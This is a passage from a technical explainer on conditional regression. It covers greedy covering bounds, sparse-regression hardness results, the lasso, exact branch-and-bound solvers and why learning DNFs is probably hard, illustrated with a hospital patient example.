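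Now divide the "cost" of each added term, which is 1, equally among the new examples it covers. If j examples were still missing, each new one pays at most g/j. In the order in which the algorithm covers them, the first example pays at most g/(μm), the next at most g/(μm − 1), and so on up to the last, which pays at most g. The total cost is the number of terms, so

$$\text{number of terms}\ \le\ g\left(\frac1{\mu m}+\frac1{\mu m-1}+\dots+\frac12+1\right)=g\,H(\mu m).$$

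Juba and colleagues take this bound from Slavík, who analysed greedy covering in 1997.

The bound on the loss follows directly. Each term has a total loss of at most εμm, so together they have at most g·H(μm) times as much. The condition covers at least μm examples, and dividing by this number gives

$$\text{average loss}\ \le\ g\,H(\mu m)\,\epsilon .$$

This holds for the sample, but on new data the coverage and the loss are slightly worse, by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. The algorithm also needs a value for μ, but Juba had already shown that a binary search can find a good one.

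The table compares the three searches for 5,000 terms, g = 4 and μm = 1,000. The last column leaves out smaller logarithmic factors and the dependence on the coverage, the losses and the tolerances.

| Search | Bound on the loss factor | In the example | Examples grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant elimination | number of possible terms | 5,000 | k log n |
| Red-blue covering | 4√(N·H(μm)) | 770 | n^k |
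| Greedy covering with few terms | g·H(μm) | 30 | gk log n |

Tolerant elimination needs few examples even though its conditions can be very long. It tests each term separately and chooses only a single limit on the loss, so it has little freedom to pick a combination of terms that fits by luck. So bounding g isn't the only way to reduce the number of examples needed. But of the three methods, only greedy covering also has a loss factor that hardly depends on the number of attributes. The factor grows with log m, and m needs to grow only with log n.

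According to Hainline and colleagues, greedy covering needs a number of examples proportional to

$$\frac{b\,g\,k}{\mu\,\epsilon\,\eta^2}\log\frac n\delta,$$

up to logarithmic factors, where η is the tolerance for coverage. The formula in the original paper has no ε in the denominator, but it seems to belong there. If the best condition is wrong for only one covered case in a thousand, it takes many covered cases to estimate that rate.

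A factor of 30 is still large, and the algorithm can actually incur part of it. Suppose μm = 120 and ε = 2 points, as in the patient rule, so a term's total loss can be at most 240 points. A term that covers 60 patients with an average error of 4 points just passes. The algorithm would choose it over a term that covers 59 patients with no error, because after the first step it compares only coverage. Two terms like the first that don't overlap would cover all 120 patients with twice the target loss. The red-blue algorithm compares losses at every step, and Juba and colleagues expect it to have a similar bound when the best condition is short, but they don't prove this.

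For squared error, the factor applies to the average of the squares, so the typical error grows by less. If that average is 30 times as large, the typical error is about 5.5 times as large.

The original algorithm can also use incomplete records, which hospitals often have. It counts a term as true for a patient only if the recorded facts prove it, using background rules if necessary. If a patient's smoking status is missing but the record mentions treatment for nicotine addiction, a suitable rule could supply the status. Another optional step uses a diagram of possible causes to delete terms with redundant literals. In the paper's example, about students who skip lectures, a student's major doesn't matter once you know whether they have learned similar material before, so a term that mentions both facts is longer than necessary.

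### When the answer is longer than the best condition

Greedy covering can return more terms than necessary, even on simple data. Suppose two terms cover seven patients each, and together they cover all fourteen. A third term covers four patients from each group. The algorithm adds this term first because it covers eight patients. Each of the first two terms would now add only three patients, so the algorithm next adds a fourth term that covers two of the remaining patients from each group. A fifth term covers the last two patients, so the condition has three terms instead of two. With 1,022 patients, the same pattern gives nine terms instead of two.

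No efficient algorithm is likely to avoid this in every case. Haussler proved that finding the shortest consistent rule made of a single "and" is NP-hard, because it is equivalent to minimum set cover, the problem of covering points with as few sets as possible. An "or" of single literals is just as hard. The reduction turns each point into a well-fitted patient and each set into an attribute that the patients in that set have. It also adds one very badly fitted patient with no attributes, which rules out every negated literal. The shortest condition that covers all the other patients is then a smallest set cover.

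NP-hardness describes what happens as problems grow, but when g is very small, a computer can try every condition. The hospital's 5,000 terms make about 2 × 10^10 three-term conditions. At 100 million conditions a second, checking them all takes three and a half minutes, and checking all four-term conditions takes three days. But the learner has to search again for every candidate regression. If it draws each candidate from two of 20 features and three of 100 patients, as a simplified sketch method might, there are about 31 million candidates. Trying all three-term conditions for each would take about 200 years. Greedy covering checks at most 5,000 terms for each one it adds, so at the same speed it could build a ten-term condition for every candidate in a little over four hours. A sensible compromise would be to use greedy covering for all the candidates, then search for a shorter condition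 only for the best few regressions.

For g = 4 and μm = 1,000, the formula g·H(μm) gives a bound of about 30 terms. This overstates the worst case, because a term can't cover a fraction of a patient. If 1,000 patients are uncovered, the first term covers at least 250. The next covers at least a quarter of the remaining 750, which is 188 after rounding up. Continuing this way, the algorithm covers everyone after at most 22 terms.

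A condition with 22 two-literal terms is still hard for a reader to check. Confirming that it doesn't cover a patient can take 44 lookups, compared with eight for a condition with four terms. A table might help. Yuan and colleagues' participants searched a table of 18 rules in about 20 seconds, although they were looking for rules that matched rather than confirming that none did.

The last terms are also the hardest to check against data. In the worst case above, each of the last four terms adds one patient. This suggests stopping early, and *Occam's Razor* describes a version of early stopping for learning a single "and". If the hospital accepts a fraction 1−γ of the target coverage, about g·ln(1/γ) terms are enough, however many examples there are. The table uses g = 4 and μm = 1,000, with the same rounding as before.

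| Terms added | Share of target coverage, at least | Loss factor, at most | Lookups to confirm a case is not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.5% | 5.8 | 8 |
| 8 | 90.1% | 8.9 | 16 |
| 11 | 95.9% | 11.5 | 22 |
| 16 | 99.1% | 16.1 | 32 |
| 22 | 100% | 22.0 | 44 |

More than half of the 22 terms serve only to cover the last tenth of the group. If people have to read the rule, eight terms with 90 percent of the target coverage are probably better than all 22. The definition of conditional regression already allows the learner to miss a small fraction of the target, so the learner can stop early as long as γ is within that tolerance.

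A shorter output also reduces the number of patients needed, because the counting argument has to include every condition the algorithm might return, not only those as short as the best one. The logarithm of the number of conditions is 31 for four terms, about 58 for eight, and about 139 for 22.

If the hospital insists on the full coverage, the logarithm is hard to remove. Juba and colleagues cite Uriel Feige's 1998 proof that no polynomial-time algorithm for covering all m points of a set can always come within a factor slightly smaller than log m of the fewest possible sets, unless every problem in NP has a nearly polynomial-time algorithm. Greedy covering is therefore about as good as possible for set cover in general. The theorem doesn't rule out better results for a fixed small g, where exhaustive search is possible in principle, or when a small part of the group can remain uncovered.

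Feige's theorem concerns the number of terms, and much less is known about the loss. Juba and colleagues point out that the benefit of a small g may not be inherent, since another algorithm might achieve an equally low loss factor without limiting the number of terms. Nobody has proved that this is impossible. If such an algorithm exists, a bound on g would still make the condition easier to read and reduce the number of examples required, but the hospital wouldn't need it for accuracy.

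### Recovering a hidden rule

The worst case may be rare in practice. Hainline and colleagues used greedy covering to search for the condition in tests where a hidden 2-DNF covers a quarter of the examples. The table gives the details from their 2018 preprint.

| | Smaller data set | Larger data set |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Yes/no attributes | 10 | 50 |
| Features | 6 | 10 |
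| Terms in the hidden condition | 4 | 16 |
| Terms found by greedy covering | 4 | 11 |
| Terms found by find-and-eliminate | 4 | 10 |

In the smaller set, the algorithm also found the right two features. Its mean squared error on the hidden group was 0.0149, not far above the 0.01 due to noise.

In the larger set, greedy covering's 11 terms covered about 98 percent of the hidden group, and find-and-eliminate's 10 terms covered about 96 percent. Coverage is so high because the terms overlap. A two-literal term is true for a quarter of all possible combinations of attributes, so 11 typical terms out of 16 would cover about 97 percent of the group, and 10 would cover about 95 percent. The extra term therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two results, and with one data set of this size they are weak evidence that greedy covering is better. The 2019 test with 5 percent of wild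 outcomes is stronger evidence, because only greedy covering found the hidden condition.

Greedy covering probably missed five terms because it stops when it reaches its target coverage, which the researchers had set at 24.65 percent of all examples, or 98.6 percent of the hidden group. In the 2019 version, they set the target at 99.8 percent of the group for a set of 10,000 examples, and the algorithm found the hidden 16-term condition. In these tests, the learned condition was never longer than the hidden one, and once it was shorter. A reader who has to check the rule might well prefer the 11-term condition.

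But these data also make the hidden group unusually easy to find. Hainline and colleagues drew the coefficients of the hidden regression from a distribution with the same small variance as the noise, so outcomes vary much less inside the group than outside it. The variance inside the group averages about 0.03 in the smaller set and 0.3 in the larger one, compared with 1 outside it. Even a regression that predicts zero for every case would have a much lower loss inside the group, and greedy covering could use that difference to find the condition.

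The regression found in the larger set had a mean squared error of 0.42, so predicting zero for the whole group would probably have been more accurate. Refitting the regression to the covered cases should correct this. A harder test would give the outcomes the same spread inside and outside the group, so that the condition could be found only by using a candidate close to the right regression.

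## What does a bound on the number of features buy, and what does it cost?

Limiting the number of features reduces the data needed, just as limiting the number of terms does, because fewer rules could then fit the sample by luck. The hospital in the example records only 20 features, so the limit would save it little data. Suppose instead that it records 1,000, including blood and genetic test results.

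In Juba's sample bound, a regression on at most s of d features contributes s log s + s log d. For d = 1,000, this is about 15 with two features and 43 with five. A regression that can use every feature contributes about d, or 1,000. The bound divides these numbers by μγ, which is 0.012 for the hospital. Ignoring constant factors, the regression therefore adds about 1,300 patients to the bound with two features, 3,600 with five and 83,000 with all of them.

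How much a limit on features reduces the total depends on the condition. A condition with at most four terms contributes about 31, so limiting the regression to two features cuts the total from 1,031 to 46. If the condition can be any selection of two-literal terms, it contributes about 2,500, and the same limit cuts the total by less than a third.

Fewer features also help when the hospital already knows the group. A least-squares regression on m cases fits some of the noise in the outcomes. With s features chosen in advance, this adds about s/m of the noise's variance to the average squared error. For 120 covered patients, that is 1.7 percent with two features and 17 percent with 20. With 120 features, the regression can usually match all 120 outcomes exactly, including their noise.

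For ordinary regression without a condition, not knowing in advance which s of the d features matter increases the data needed by a factor of about log d, which is about 7 for 1,000 features. *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos, 2025) gives the requirement as roughly (s log d)/ε cases for a prediction error of ε, compared with s/ε if the features are known. But the only method known to need so few cases on every data set tries every set of s features, which is slow. With about d cases, a regression on all the features predicts well and takes little time, but it has too many terms for people to read.

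### Trying every set of features

Find-and-eliminate runs about d^s × m^(s+1) rounds, because it tries every choice of s features with every choice of s+1 cases. The table shows the number of rounds for 1,000 patients, leaving out sign patterns that only repeat others.

| Features used | Features on record | Sets of features | Choices of patients | Systems to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 190 | 1.7 × 10^8 | 1.3 × 10^11 |
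| 2 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 1.7 × 10^8 | 3.3 × 10^14 |
| 5 | 20 | 15,504 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 6.8 × 10^20 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 8.25 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 3.6 × 10^29 |

At a million systems a second, choosing two features out of 20 takes about a day and a half, and choosing two out of 1,000 takes ten years. Choosing five out of 20 takes more than 20 million years, mostly because there are so many ways to choose six patients. If the hospital draws the six from only 100 patients, as Hainline and colleagues did in their tests, the time falls to about 19 years. Searching for a condition under each candidate takes additional time.

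### What is hard once s can grow

For any fixed s, the number of rounds is polynomial. Juba's guarantee doesn't extend to an s that grows with the data, because ordinary sparse regression is a special case of the task, where the condition covers everyone. In 1995, Balas Natarajan proved that finding the sparsest regression with a given error is NP-hard.

Fitting a regression exactly with a limited number of features can require solving the exact cover problem, which is NP-hard. Suppose six patients all have an outcome of 1, and each feature equals 1 for three of them and 0 for the others. Two features can fit everyone exactly only if they split the patients into two separate groups of three. Otherwise, some patient has a 0 for both features and gets a prediction of 0. With 3,000 patients and a limit of 1,000 features, an exact fit requires 1,000 groups of three that include every patient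 exactly once.

Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014) also proved a limit on how close a polynomial-time algorithm can come to the best sparse regression. *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) summarises the result. For some tables of features, no polynomial-time algorithm that returns an s-sparse regression can always predict better than the lasso, a standard method explained below. The proof assumes that small circuits can't solve every problem in NP, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. It also sets s to about a quarter of the number of features, so it doesn't show that choosing five out of 1,000 is hard.

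Gupte and colleagues provide evidence for much smaller s, and for randomly generated data rather than only the worst case. They start from a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The task is to find the grid point that a given nearby point came from. New encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on the difficulty of such problems. In the version used here, the grid point is a sum of known vectors, each with an unknown plus or minus sign.

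Gupte and colleagues turn this into a regression by splitting the signs into s blocks and creating one feature for every pattern of signs in a block. With 20 signs and s = 5, each block has four signs and 16 possible patterns, which makes 80 features. Extra rows of data push the regression to use one feature from each block, and the five chosen features then determine all 20 signs. So if the lattice problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can improve on the lasso's error guarantee by more than a certain margin on these data. The result is also evidence that no algorithm is much faster than trying all d^s sets.

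**Regressions that needn't be sparse.** *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression* (2024) examines whether the task becomes easier if an algorithm can return any coefficients, not just sparse ones. It shows that an efficient algorithm of this kind would also solve another statistical problem with the same number of cases. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the evidence that this other problem is hard depends on a variant of the low-degree conjecture. Roughly, this conjecture holds that if simple polynomials of the data can't solve certain statistical problems, no efficient algorithm can. They add that the result rules out only sample sizes that grow more slowly than s². For s = 5 that is around 25 cases, which a hospital could easily collect.

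**Extra features.** A newer result concerns how many more features than necessary an efficient algorithm has to use, which depends on the restricted condition number, κ. This is the largest sum of squared predictions divided by the smallest, over all lists of coefficients that have few nonzero entries and whose squares add up to 1. For two features on the same scale, κ is 1 if they are uncorrelated, 19 if their correlation is 0.9, and 199 if it is 0.99.

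An algorithm by Axiotis and Sviridenko matches the error of the best s-feature regression using a number of features proportional to sκ. *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares* (Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff, 2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee this with a number of features proportional to s times a smaller power of κ, such as κ^0.99. A Gemini-based AI system at Google first found the proof. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, κ is at least 19. For s = 2 and a constant factor of 1, the bound is then at least 38 features, nearly twice as many as the hospital in the original example records.

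The proof turns a network into a regression with one feature for each node. Each link becomes a case with an outcome of 0 and a prediction equal to the difference between the coefficients of the two linked nodes. Each node also becomes a case that favors a positive coefficient for that node. A regression with s nonzero coefficients then fits best if its s nodes link mostly to one another, because each link from one of them to a node with a coefficient of zero adds error. The proof assumes the small-set expansion hypothesis, which holds that no efficient algorithm can distinguish networks that contain such a group from networks where almost all links from every group of that size lead outside the group.

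Lin and colleagues also describe an earlier theorem by Foster, Karloff and Thaler that the task remains hard even when an algorithm may use many more features than necessary and make larger errors. The theorem assumes that randomized algorithms can't solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly longer than polynomial time.

Local search, which improves a regression in small steps, can fail when the low-error solutions form separate clusters. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a survey by Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), describes some sparse regression problems where they do. A search that starts in the wrong cluster has to pass through solutions with higher error to reach the right one, so a method that accepts only improvements never reaches it.

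A hospital's own data may still not be hard in this way. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that if the s relevant features are a random selection, a polynomial-time algorithm predicts well on practically any table of features, though the number of cases it needs grows with s⁴ log d instead of s log d. So the problem is hard only when the relevant features match the correlations in the data in a particular way. The theorem guarantees good predictions but not a sparse regression, so it is of limited use to a doctor who wants to read the rule.

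### When the lasso works

The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, doesn't search through sets of features. It chooses the coefficients a that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\langle a,y_i\rangle-z_i\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|a_j| ,$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty on the absolute coefficients. A computer can solve this quickly even for many features, because the function is convex and so has no local minimum apart from the best one.

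The penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero. If the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.5, coefficients of 3, 0.4 and −0.2 become 2.5, 0 and 0. The remaining coefficient is now too small, so people often refit the regression with only the selected features.

With features scaled to a typical size of 1, the lasso predicts well if the number of cases is large compared with log d times the square of the sum of the absolute values of the true coefficients. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use this standard bound to explain why the lasso works on well-conditioned data. In such data, a few large coefficients would produce large predictions, so a rule with predictions of ordinary size must have small coefficients.

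Strongly correlated features can break this link. Suppose two features are the cigarettes a patient smoked per day this year and last year, and the outcome depends on the change. If the change is typically a hundredth of either number, the true coefficients must be about 100 and −100. Their absolute values add up to 200, and the bound on the number of cases is 40,000 times as large as for a single coefficient of 1. The lasso will probably select a third feature instead, one that predicts the outcome less well but needs only a small coefficient.

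Hospital data often contain several measurements of nearly the same thing. Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026) warn in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* that the lasso and other approximations can give poor results when features are highly correlated. They consider this a particular problem in healthcare, where accuracy and interpretability matter most. The lasso also doesn't directly limit the number of features, so the hospital has to try different values of λ to get exactly two.

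### What exact solvers can handle

Exact solvers find the best regression with a few features and prove that no other set of features of the same size does better. Most use branch and bound. To choose five of 1,000 features, the solver splits the possible regressions into those that may use a certain feature and those that can't, splits each part again on another feature, and so on. For each part, it computes a lower bound on the error by solving an easier problem in which a feature can be partly included. If this bound is higher than the error of the best regression found so far, the solver discards the part without checking the regressions in it.

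The table shows how large these problems have become. The 2016 figures come from *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection* (2026). The 2025 figures come from *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Liu and colleagues. The rest come from *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (Lucas, Meng and Mazumder, 2026).

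| Solver | Cases | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Best subset selection as a mixed-integer program, 2016 | thousands | hundreds |
| General commercial solvers | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| L0BnB, a specialised solver | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| First-order method, 2025, artificial data | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| First-order method, 2025, response to cancer drugs | 822 | 2,200 |
| First-order method, 2025, DOROTHEA benchmark (yes/no outcomes) | 1,950 | 91,598 |
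| Branch and bound on a graphics processor, 2026 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The DOROTHEA data has about 5 × 10^22 possible sets of five features. On the largest problems, Lucas and colleagues' method ran 35 times as fast on a graphics processor as on an ordinary processor. It was also six times as fast as L0BnB, while commercial solvers ran out of memory. Liu and colleagues report speedups of 10 to 100 times on ordinary processors, and about another 10 times on graphics processors.

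The task is still NP-hard, so a solver may take far longer on another data set of the same size. Both 2026 methods also add a penalty on squared coefficients, which gives them tighter lower bounds. The regression they certify therefore minimizes the error plus this penalty.

An exact solver needs the cases to fit as input, so it can't replace the list of candidates in find-and-eliminate. But once the hospital has a condition, a solver could pick the best five of 1,000 features for the patients that the condition covers.

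### A short condition with every feature

If the hospital drops the limit on features, find-and-eliminate becomes impractical because, even with 20 features, it would have to try every choice of 21 patients. The alternatives fit regressions to whole terms instead.

The simplest is Juba's weak algorithm. It runs in time polynomial in d but returns only one term, so it may cover only about μ/n^k of the population. Juba doesn't analyse conditions with few terms, but the same proof gives a much better guarantee for them. If the best condition has g terms, at least one of them covers μ/g of the population or more. Up to constant factors, the algorithm then returns a term with at least this coverage and an average loss of at most g times the target. For the patient rule, μ/g is 4 percent of the population.

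In the hospital's sample, the smoking term covers 60 of the 120 patients in the group. If the algorithm returns this term, the doctor has to check only two literals in the condition but gets no prediction for the other 60 patients. The doctor also has to read a regression with 20 coefficients. Estimating these coefficients from only 60 patients adds about a third of the noise variance to the squared error.

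### Grouping terms with similar regressions

Calderon and colleagues recover nearly the whole group by combining terms. If one regression fits everyone in the group, then regressions fitted to its terms separately should have similar coefficients. Their algorithm adapts a list-learning method by Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, and uses terms in place of individual cases:

1. Delete terms that cover very few cases, and copy any case that satisfies several terms so that each term has its own.
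2. Fit a regression to every term at once, with a penalty that pulls all the coefficients towards a small region.
3. For each term, look for other terms whose averaged coefficients also fit it well and which together cover enough cases. Reduce the weight of terms for which this fails.
4. Cluster the terms by their coefficients, and repeat the fitting within each cluster. Each round halves the distance between the good terms' coefficients and the right ones.
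5. When the clusters are small enough, list their centres as candidate regressions, and build a condition for each by greedy covering.

The final list has about 1/μ candidates, or eight for the hospital, compared with billions of systems for find-and-eliminate. The algorithm also summarises the cases in each term in a small table of sums, so the time for the main steps doesn't depend on the number of patients.

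The learned condition covers at least (1−γ)μ of the population, and its loss exceeds the target by a factor of about g log(μm), plus an error that shrinks with more data. But the number of examples the guarantee requires grows with d³, so going from 20 to 1,000 features multiplies it by 125,000. Calderon and colleagues say they did not try to reduce this requirement. The condition can have up to 3g/γ terms, which is 90 for g = 3 and γ = 0.1, so in the worst case a doctor would have to check a long condition as well as a long regression.

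**Similar covariances.** The guarantee also assumes that the features have about the same variances and covariances within each term as in the whole group. Suppose the former asbestos workers in the patient rule all received nearly the same radiation dose. The hospital could then learn almost nothing about the dose coefficient from their records, and a regression fitted to them could differ greatly from one fitted to the smokers, even though a single regression fits both. Even if their doses varied, the patient rule would probably violate the assumption, because everyone who satisfies the smoking term smokes and many of the others don't. The hospital can't test the assumption in advance because it hasn't found the group yet.

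In one experiment, Calderon and colleagues used the sine of a single feature between −π and π, plus noise, as the outcome, and cut-offs at −π/2, 0 and π/2 as the attributes. They required the condition to cover at least half of the data. The candidate condition with the lowest error covered the middle section, from −π/2 to π/2, where the sine curve is closest to a straight line.

A larger test had 100,000 cases, seven attributes and ten features, with a hidden four-term condition that covered half of the cases. The algorithm found the hidden condition, but it also returned other conditions with lower error. If the published settings are right, this isn't surprising. The noise in the cases the hidden condition covered had a variance of 100, while the outcomes in the other cases were random numbers between −10 and 10, with a variance of about 33. Predicting zero for those other cases would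 therefore give a lower squared error than the hidden rule gives on the cases it covers.

On two real data sets, with 1,025 and 2,703 training cases, the algorithm's loss was usually lower than that of Hainline and colleagues' sparse method, and otherwise comparable. The algorithm took a few hours, while the sparse method took a few days of cloud computing. For these tests, the researchers ran a reduced version of the algorithm 50 times and kept the condition with the lowest training loss. With a target coverage of 20 percent, ten of the 50 runs overfitted badly.

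On the second data set, the loss was much higher at a target coverage of 60 percent than at 80 percent. A perfect search couldn't produce this result, because a condition that covers 80 percent also meets the lower target. Calderon and colleagues suspect that the estimated coefficients were inaccurate, and recommend trying a series of coverage targets. On two smaller data sets, with a few hundred cases each, numerical problems stopped the algorithm early and the sparse method did better. The algorithm is therefore practical for thousands of cases and a moderate number of features, but not for small samples.

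### Removing the assumption

Juba and Liang call the assumption of similar covariances "extremely restrictive", because it lets terms differ in little besides their averages. Conditional regression is useful only if relationships vary across the population, so it would be odd if the covariances did not vary too.

Their method treats the regression as a geometric problem. If you add the outcome to each patient's list of features, the patients who fit a linear rule lie close to a flat surface, and finding that surface gives the coefficients. The unknowns are the surface, the errors and a weight of 0 or 1 for each term, which shows whether the term belongs to the condition. A good solution must satisfy a set of polynomial equations and inequalities in these unknowns.

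Solving such a system directly is hard in general. Juba and Liang use sum-of-squares optimization, which replaces each product of up to 12 unknowns with a new variable. This turns the system into a convex problem over a large matrix. The solution gives about 1/μ candidate surfaces, and the same greedy covering as before builds a condition for each. The method still assumes that the data don't have very heavy tails and that the errors within the group behave like Gaussian noise.

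The running time and the number of examples are polynomial, but the exponents are very high. For the hospital's 5,000 terms, products of the term weights alone give the matrix about 2 × 10^19 rows. The number of examples from the group grows with the sixteenth power of (d log d)/μ, so doubling the number of features multiplies the number of examples by more than 65,000. For 20 features and μ = 0.12, the formula gives a number with 44 digits.

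The theorem as printed allows an error of order 1/μ in the position of the surface, which is too loose to be useful. The proof gives a better bound, which shrinks as the fourth root of the number of cases grows. Juba and Liang describe the algorithm as impractical and their contribution as "strictly theoretical", but note that sum-of-squares algorithms for similar problems have often led to practical ones later. In theory, the algorithm would give a doctor 20 coefficients to read, but no usable program exists yet to produce them.

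The table compares the guarantees when the best condition has g terms and every feature lies between −1 and 1. It leaves out constant factors and the dependence on other quantities.

| Method | Features in the regression | Coverage, at least | Loss factor | Examples for the regression grow with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find-and-eliminate | s | (1−γ)μ | 1, if every covered case fits | s log d |
| One term at a time | d | μ/g | g | d⁴ |
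| Clustering of terms | d | (1−γ)μ | g log(μm) | d³ |
| Sum of squares | d | (1−γ)μ | g log(μm) | (d log d)¹⁶ |

To get a short regression, a hospital could use the clustering method to find a group and then an exact solver to choose two features for it. The resulting regression may predict poorly, because the clustering method picks groups in which all the features together predict well, and two of them may not be enough.

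## Why are the conditions limited to short terms?

All the methods so far build their conditions from terms of at most k literals, and k has to stay small. This excludes some conditions that a doctor could easily read. A single "and" of ten facts, such as "over 60, a smoker, a city dweller, not physically active" plus six others, takes at most ten lookups to check, while the 22-term condition that greedy covering might return can take 44.

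One obstacle is the number of possible terms. The table shows how this number grows for the hospital's 50 yes/no attributes, and how long a computer would need to test every term once at 100 million terms a second. A conditional regression would have to repeat the tests for each candidate regression.

| Literals in the term | Possible terms | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,900 | less than a millisecond |
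| 5 | 6.8 × 10^7 | 0.7 seconds |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 29 hours |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10^19 | 16,000 years |
| any number | 7.2 × 10^23 | 230 million years |

Valiant's 1984 paper gave a fast way to learn an "and" of any length from labelled data, so a large number of possible conditions doesn't by itself make the search hard. Suppose someone has marked which patients belong to the group. The learner starts with all 100 literals and deletes each one that is false for at least one member. It never deletes a literal in the correct "and", because those literals are true for every member.

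In a conditional regression, the data don't label which patients belong to the group. A patient whom the regression fits well may still be outside the group, so deleting literals because of that patient could remove ones that belong in the condition. A badly fitted patient is certainly outside, but this shows only that at least one literal of the "and" is false for that patient, not which one. Find-and-eliminate can list every short term, so it needs only the badly fitted patients.

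### What an algorithm for long "ands" could do

Juba shows that an algorithm for conditional regression that allowed an "and" of any length as the condition could also learn every DNF, with terms of any length, from arbitrary data. Theorists suspect that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this.

The argument begins with the yes/no form of condition search, where the learner looks for a condition that covers many good cases and few bad ones. Juba turns this data into a regression problem with a single feature that equals 1 in every case, so the regression predicts the same number a for all of them. Each good case gets the outcome 0, and each bad case gets 0 or 1 by coin flip. The tolerance ε is 1/3.

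If some "and" covers only good cases, a = 0 fits all of them exactly. A good rule therefore exists, and the regression algorithm must return one, with some number a′ and some condition c′. No number is within 1/3 of both 0 and 1, so a′ misses a bad case with a probability of at least one half. If the algorithm guarantees that a′ misses at most a fraction γ/2 of the covered cases, then

$$\tfrac12\Pr[\text{bad}\mid c'(x)=1]\ \le\ \Pr\big[\,|a'-z|>\tfrac13\;\big|\;c'(x)=1\,\big]\ \le\ \tfrac{\gamma}{2},$$

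and at most a fraction γ of the covered cases are bad. To find a condition with at most 10 percent bad cases, you ask for a regression that misses at most 5 percent.

The coin flips are essential because, if every bad case had the outcome 1, the algorithm could return a′ = 1 with a condition that covers only bad cases, and this rule would fit perfectly. With random outcomes, no single number fits the bad cases. The condition also can't pick out the bad cases with outcome 0, because it depends only on the attributes.

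The same construction works for average squared error. On a bad case, the expected squared error is at least 1/4, whatever a′ is. So if the best "and" covers a fraction ε of bad cases, and the regression algorithm has approximation factor p, the condition it returns covers a fraction of at most 2pε. Even a regression algorithm with a large approximation factor would therefore solve a version of condition search that tolerates exceptions.

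Juba proved in the earlier paper on abduction that a condition search for "ands" could be used to learn DNFs. One way to do this is to recover the DNF piece by piece. Suppose an unknown DNF with 20 terms is true for 40 percent of cases. At least one of its terms then covers 2 percent or more. That term is an "and", and every case it covers is positive, so the search is guaranteed to find some condition with reasonable coverage and few negative cases. The learner predicts "yes" wherever this condition holds, sets those cases aside and searches again among the rest. It stops when hardly any positive cases remain and predicts "no" for the rest.

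The procedure takes a polynomial number of rounds because each round removes a reasonable share of the remaining cases. If each condition covers at most a fraction γ of negative cases, then all the conditions together also cover at most a fraction γ of negative cases. The final predictor is therefore wrong for at most a fraction γ of the population, plus the few positive cases that it never covered.

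Both steps work even if the search returns any test that a computer can evaluate quickly, instead of an "and", and even if that test's coverage is far below that of the best "and". So the problem is hard even without requiring a readable answer. The regression doesn't cause the difficulty either, because in Juba's construction it has one feature and the right coefficient is 0.

The argument also covers any richer kind of condition that can express an "and". A decision tree can express one with a single path, and a halfspace can do it by giving each literal a weight of 1 and requiring the sum to reach the number of literals. Juba concludes that finding such conditions also seems infeasible when the data can be of any kind.

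A hospital can still search for longer terms. Adding a literal to a term never increases the number of patients it covers, so once a term covers too few, the search can discard it and every longer term that contains it. With 50 attributes this may be fast enough. The theory suggests only that no such method runs in polynomial time on every possible data set.

### Why learning DNFs is probably hard

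Valiant posed the problem of learning DNFs from examples in 1984, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that works for arbitrary data. Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues (2025), in *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks*, review the fastest methods. Valiant's own takes about n^g steps for g terms, which is still the best when g is small. For many terms, an algorithm by Klivans and Servedio takes

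$$2^{O(n^{1/3}\log g\,\log n)}$$

steps. This is much less than 2^n but far more than any polynomial.

Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, explain why the usual way to show that a problem is hard, proving it NP-hard, doesn't work for learners that may return any kind of predictor. Such proofs show that it is hard to tell whether any rule of a given form fits the data, but these learners can avoid that question by finding a rule of another form. The paper also cites a theorem by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao that many standard ways of deriving hardness for such learners from NP-hardness must fail, unless a widely held belief about complexity classes is wrong.

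Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, therefore start from a different assumption, about random logical formulas. A K-SAT formula is an "and" of clauses, each of which is an "or" of K literals. It is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its n variables makes every clause true. A random formula with many clauses is almost never satisfiable. A given choice satisfies a random clause of three literals with probability 7/8, so with 100 variables and 600 clauses, the expected number of satisfying choices is 2^100 × (7/8)^600, or about one in 50,000.

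Although a random formula with enough clauses is probably unsatisfiable, a refutation algorithm has to prove it. The algorithm must report "unsatisfiable" for most random formulas and never for a satisfiable one. More clauses make this easier because they give more chances to find a contradiction. The best polynomial-time algorithms that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz cite need about n^(K/2) clauses. The two researchers assume only that the exponent must grow without limit as K grows, which is a much weaker assumption than that n^(K/2) is optimal. A polynomial-time algorithm that needs only, say, n^10 clauses however long the clauses are would prove them wrong.

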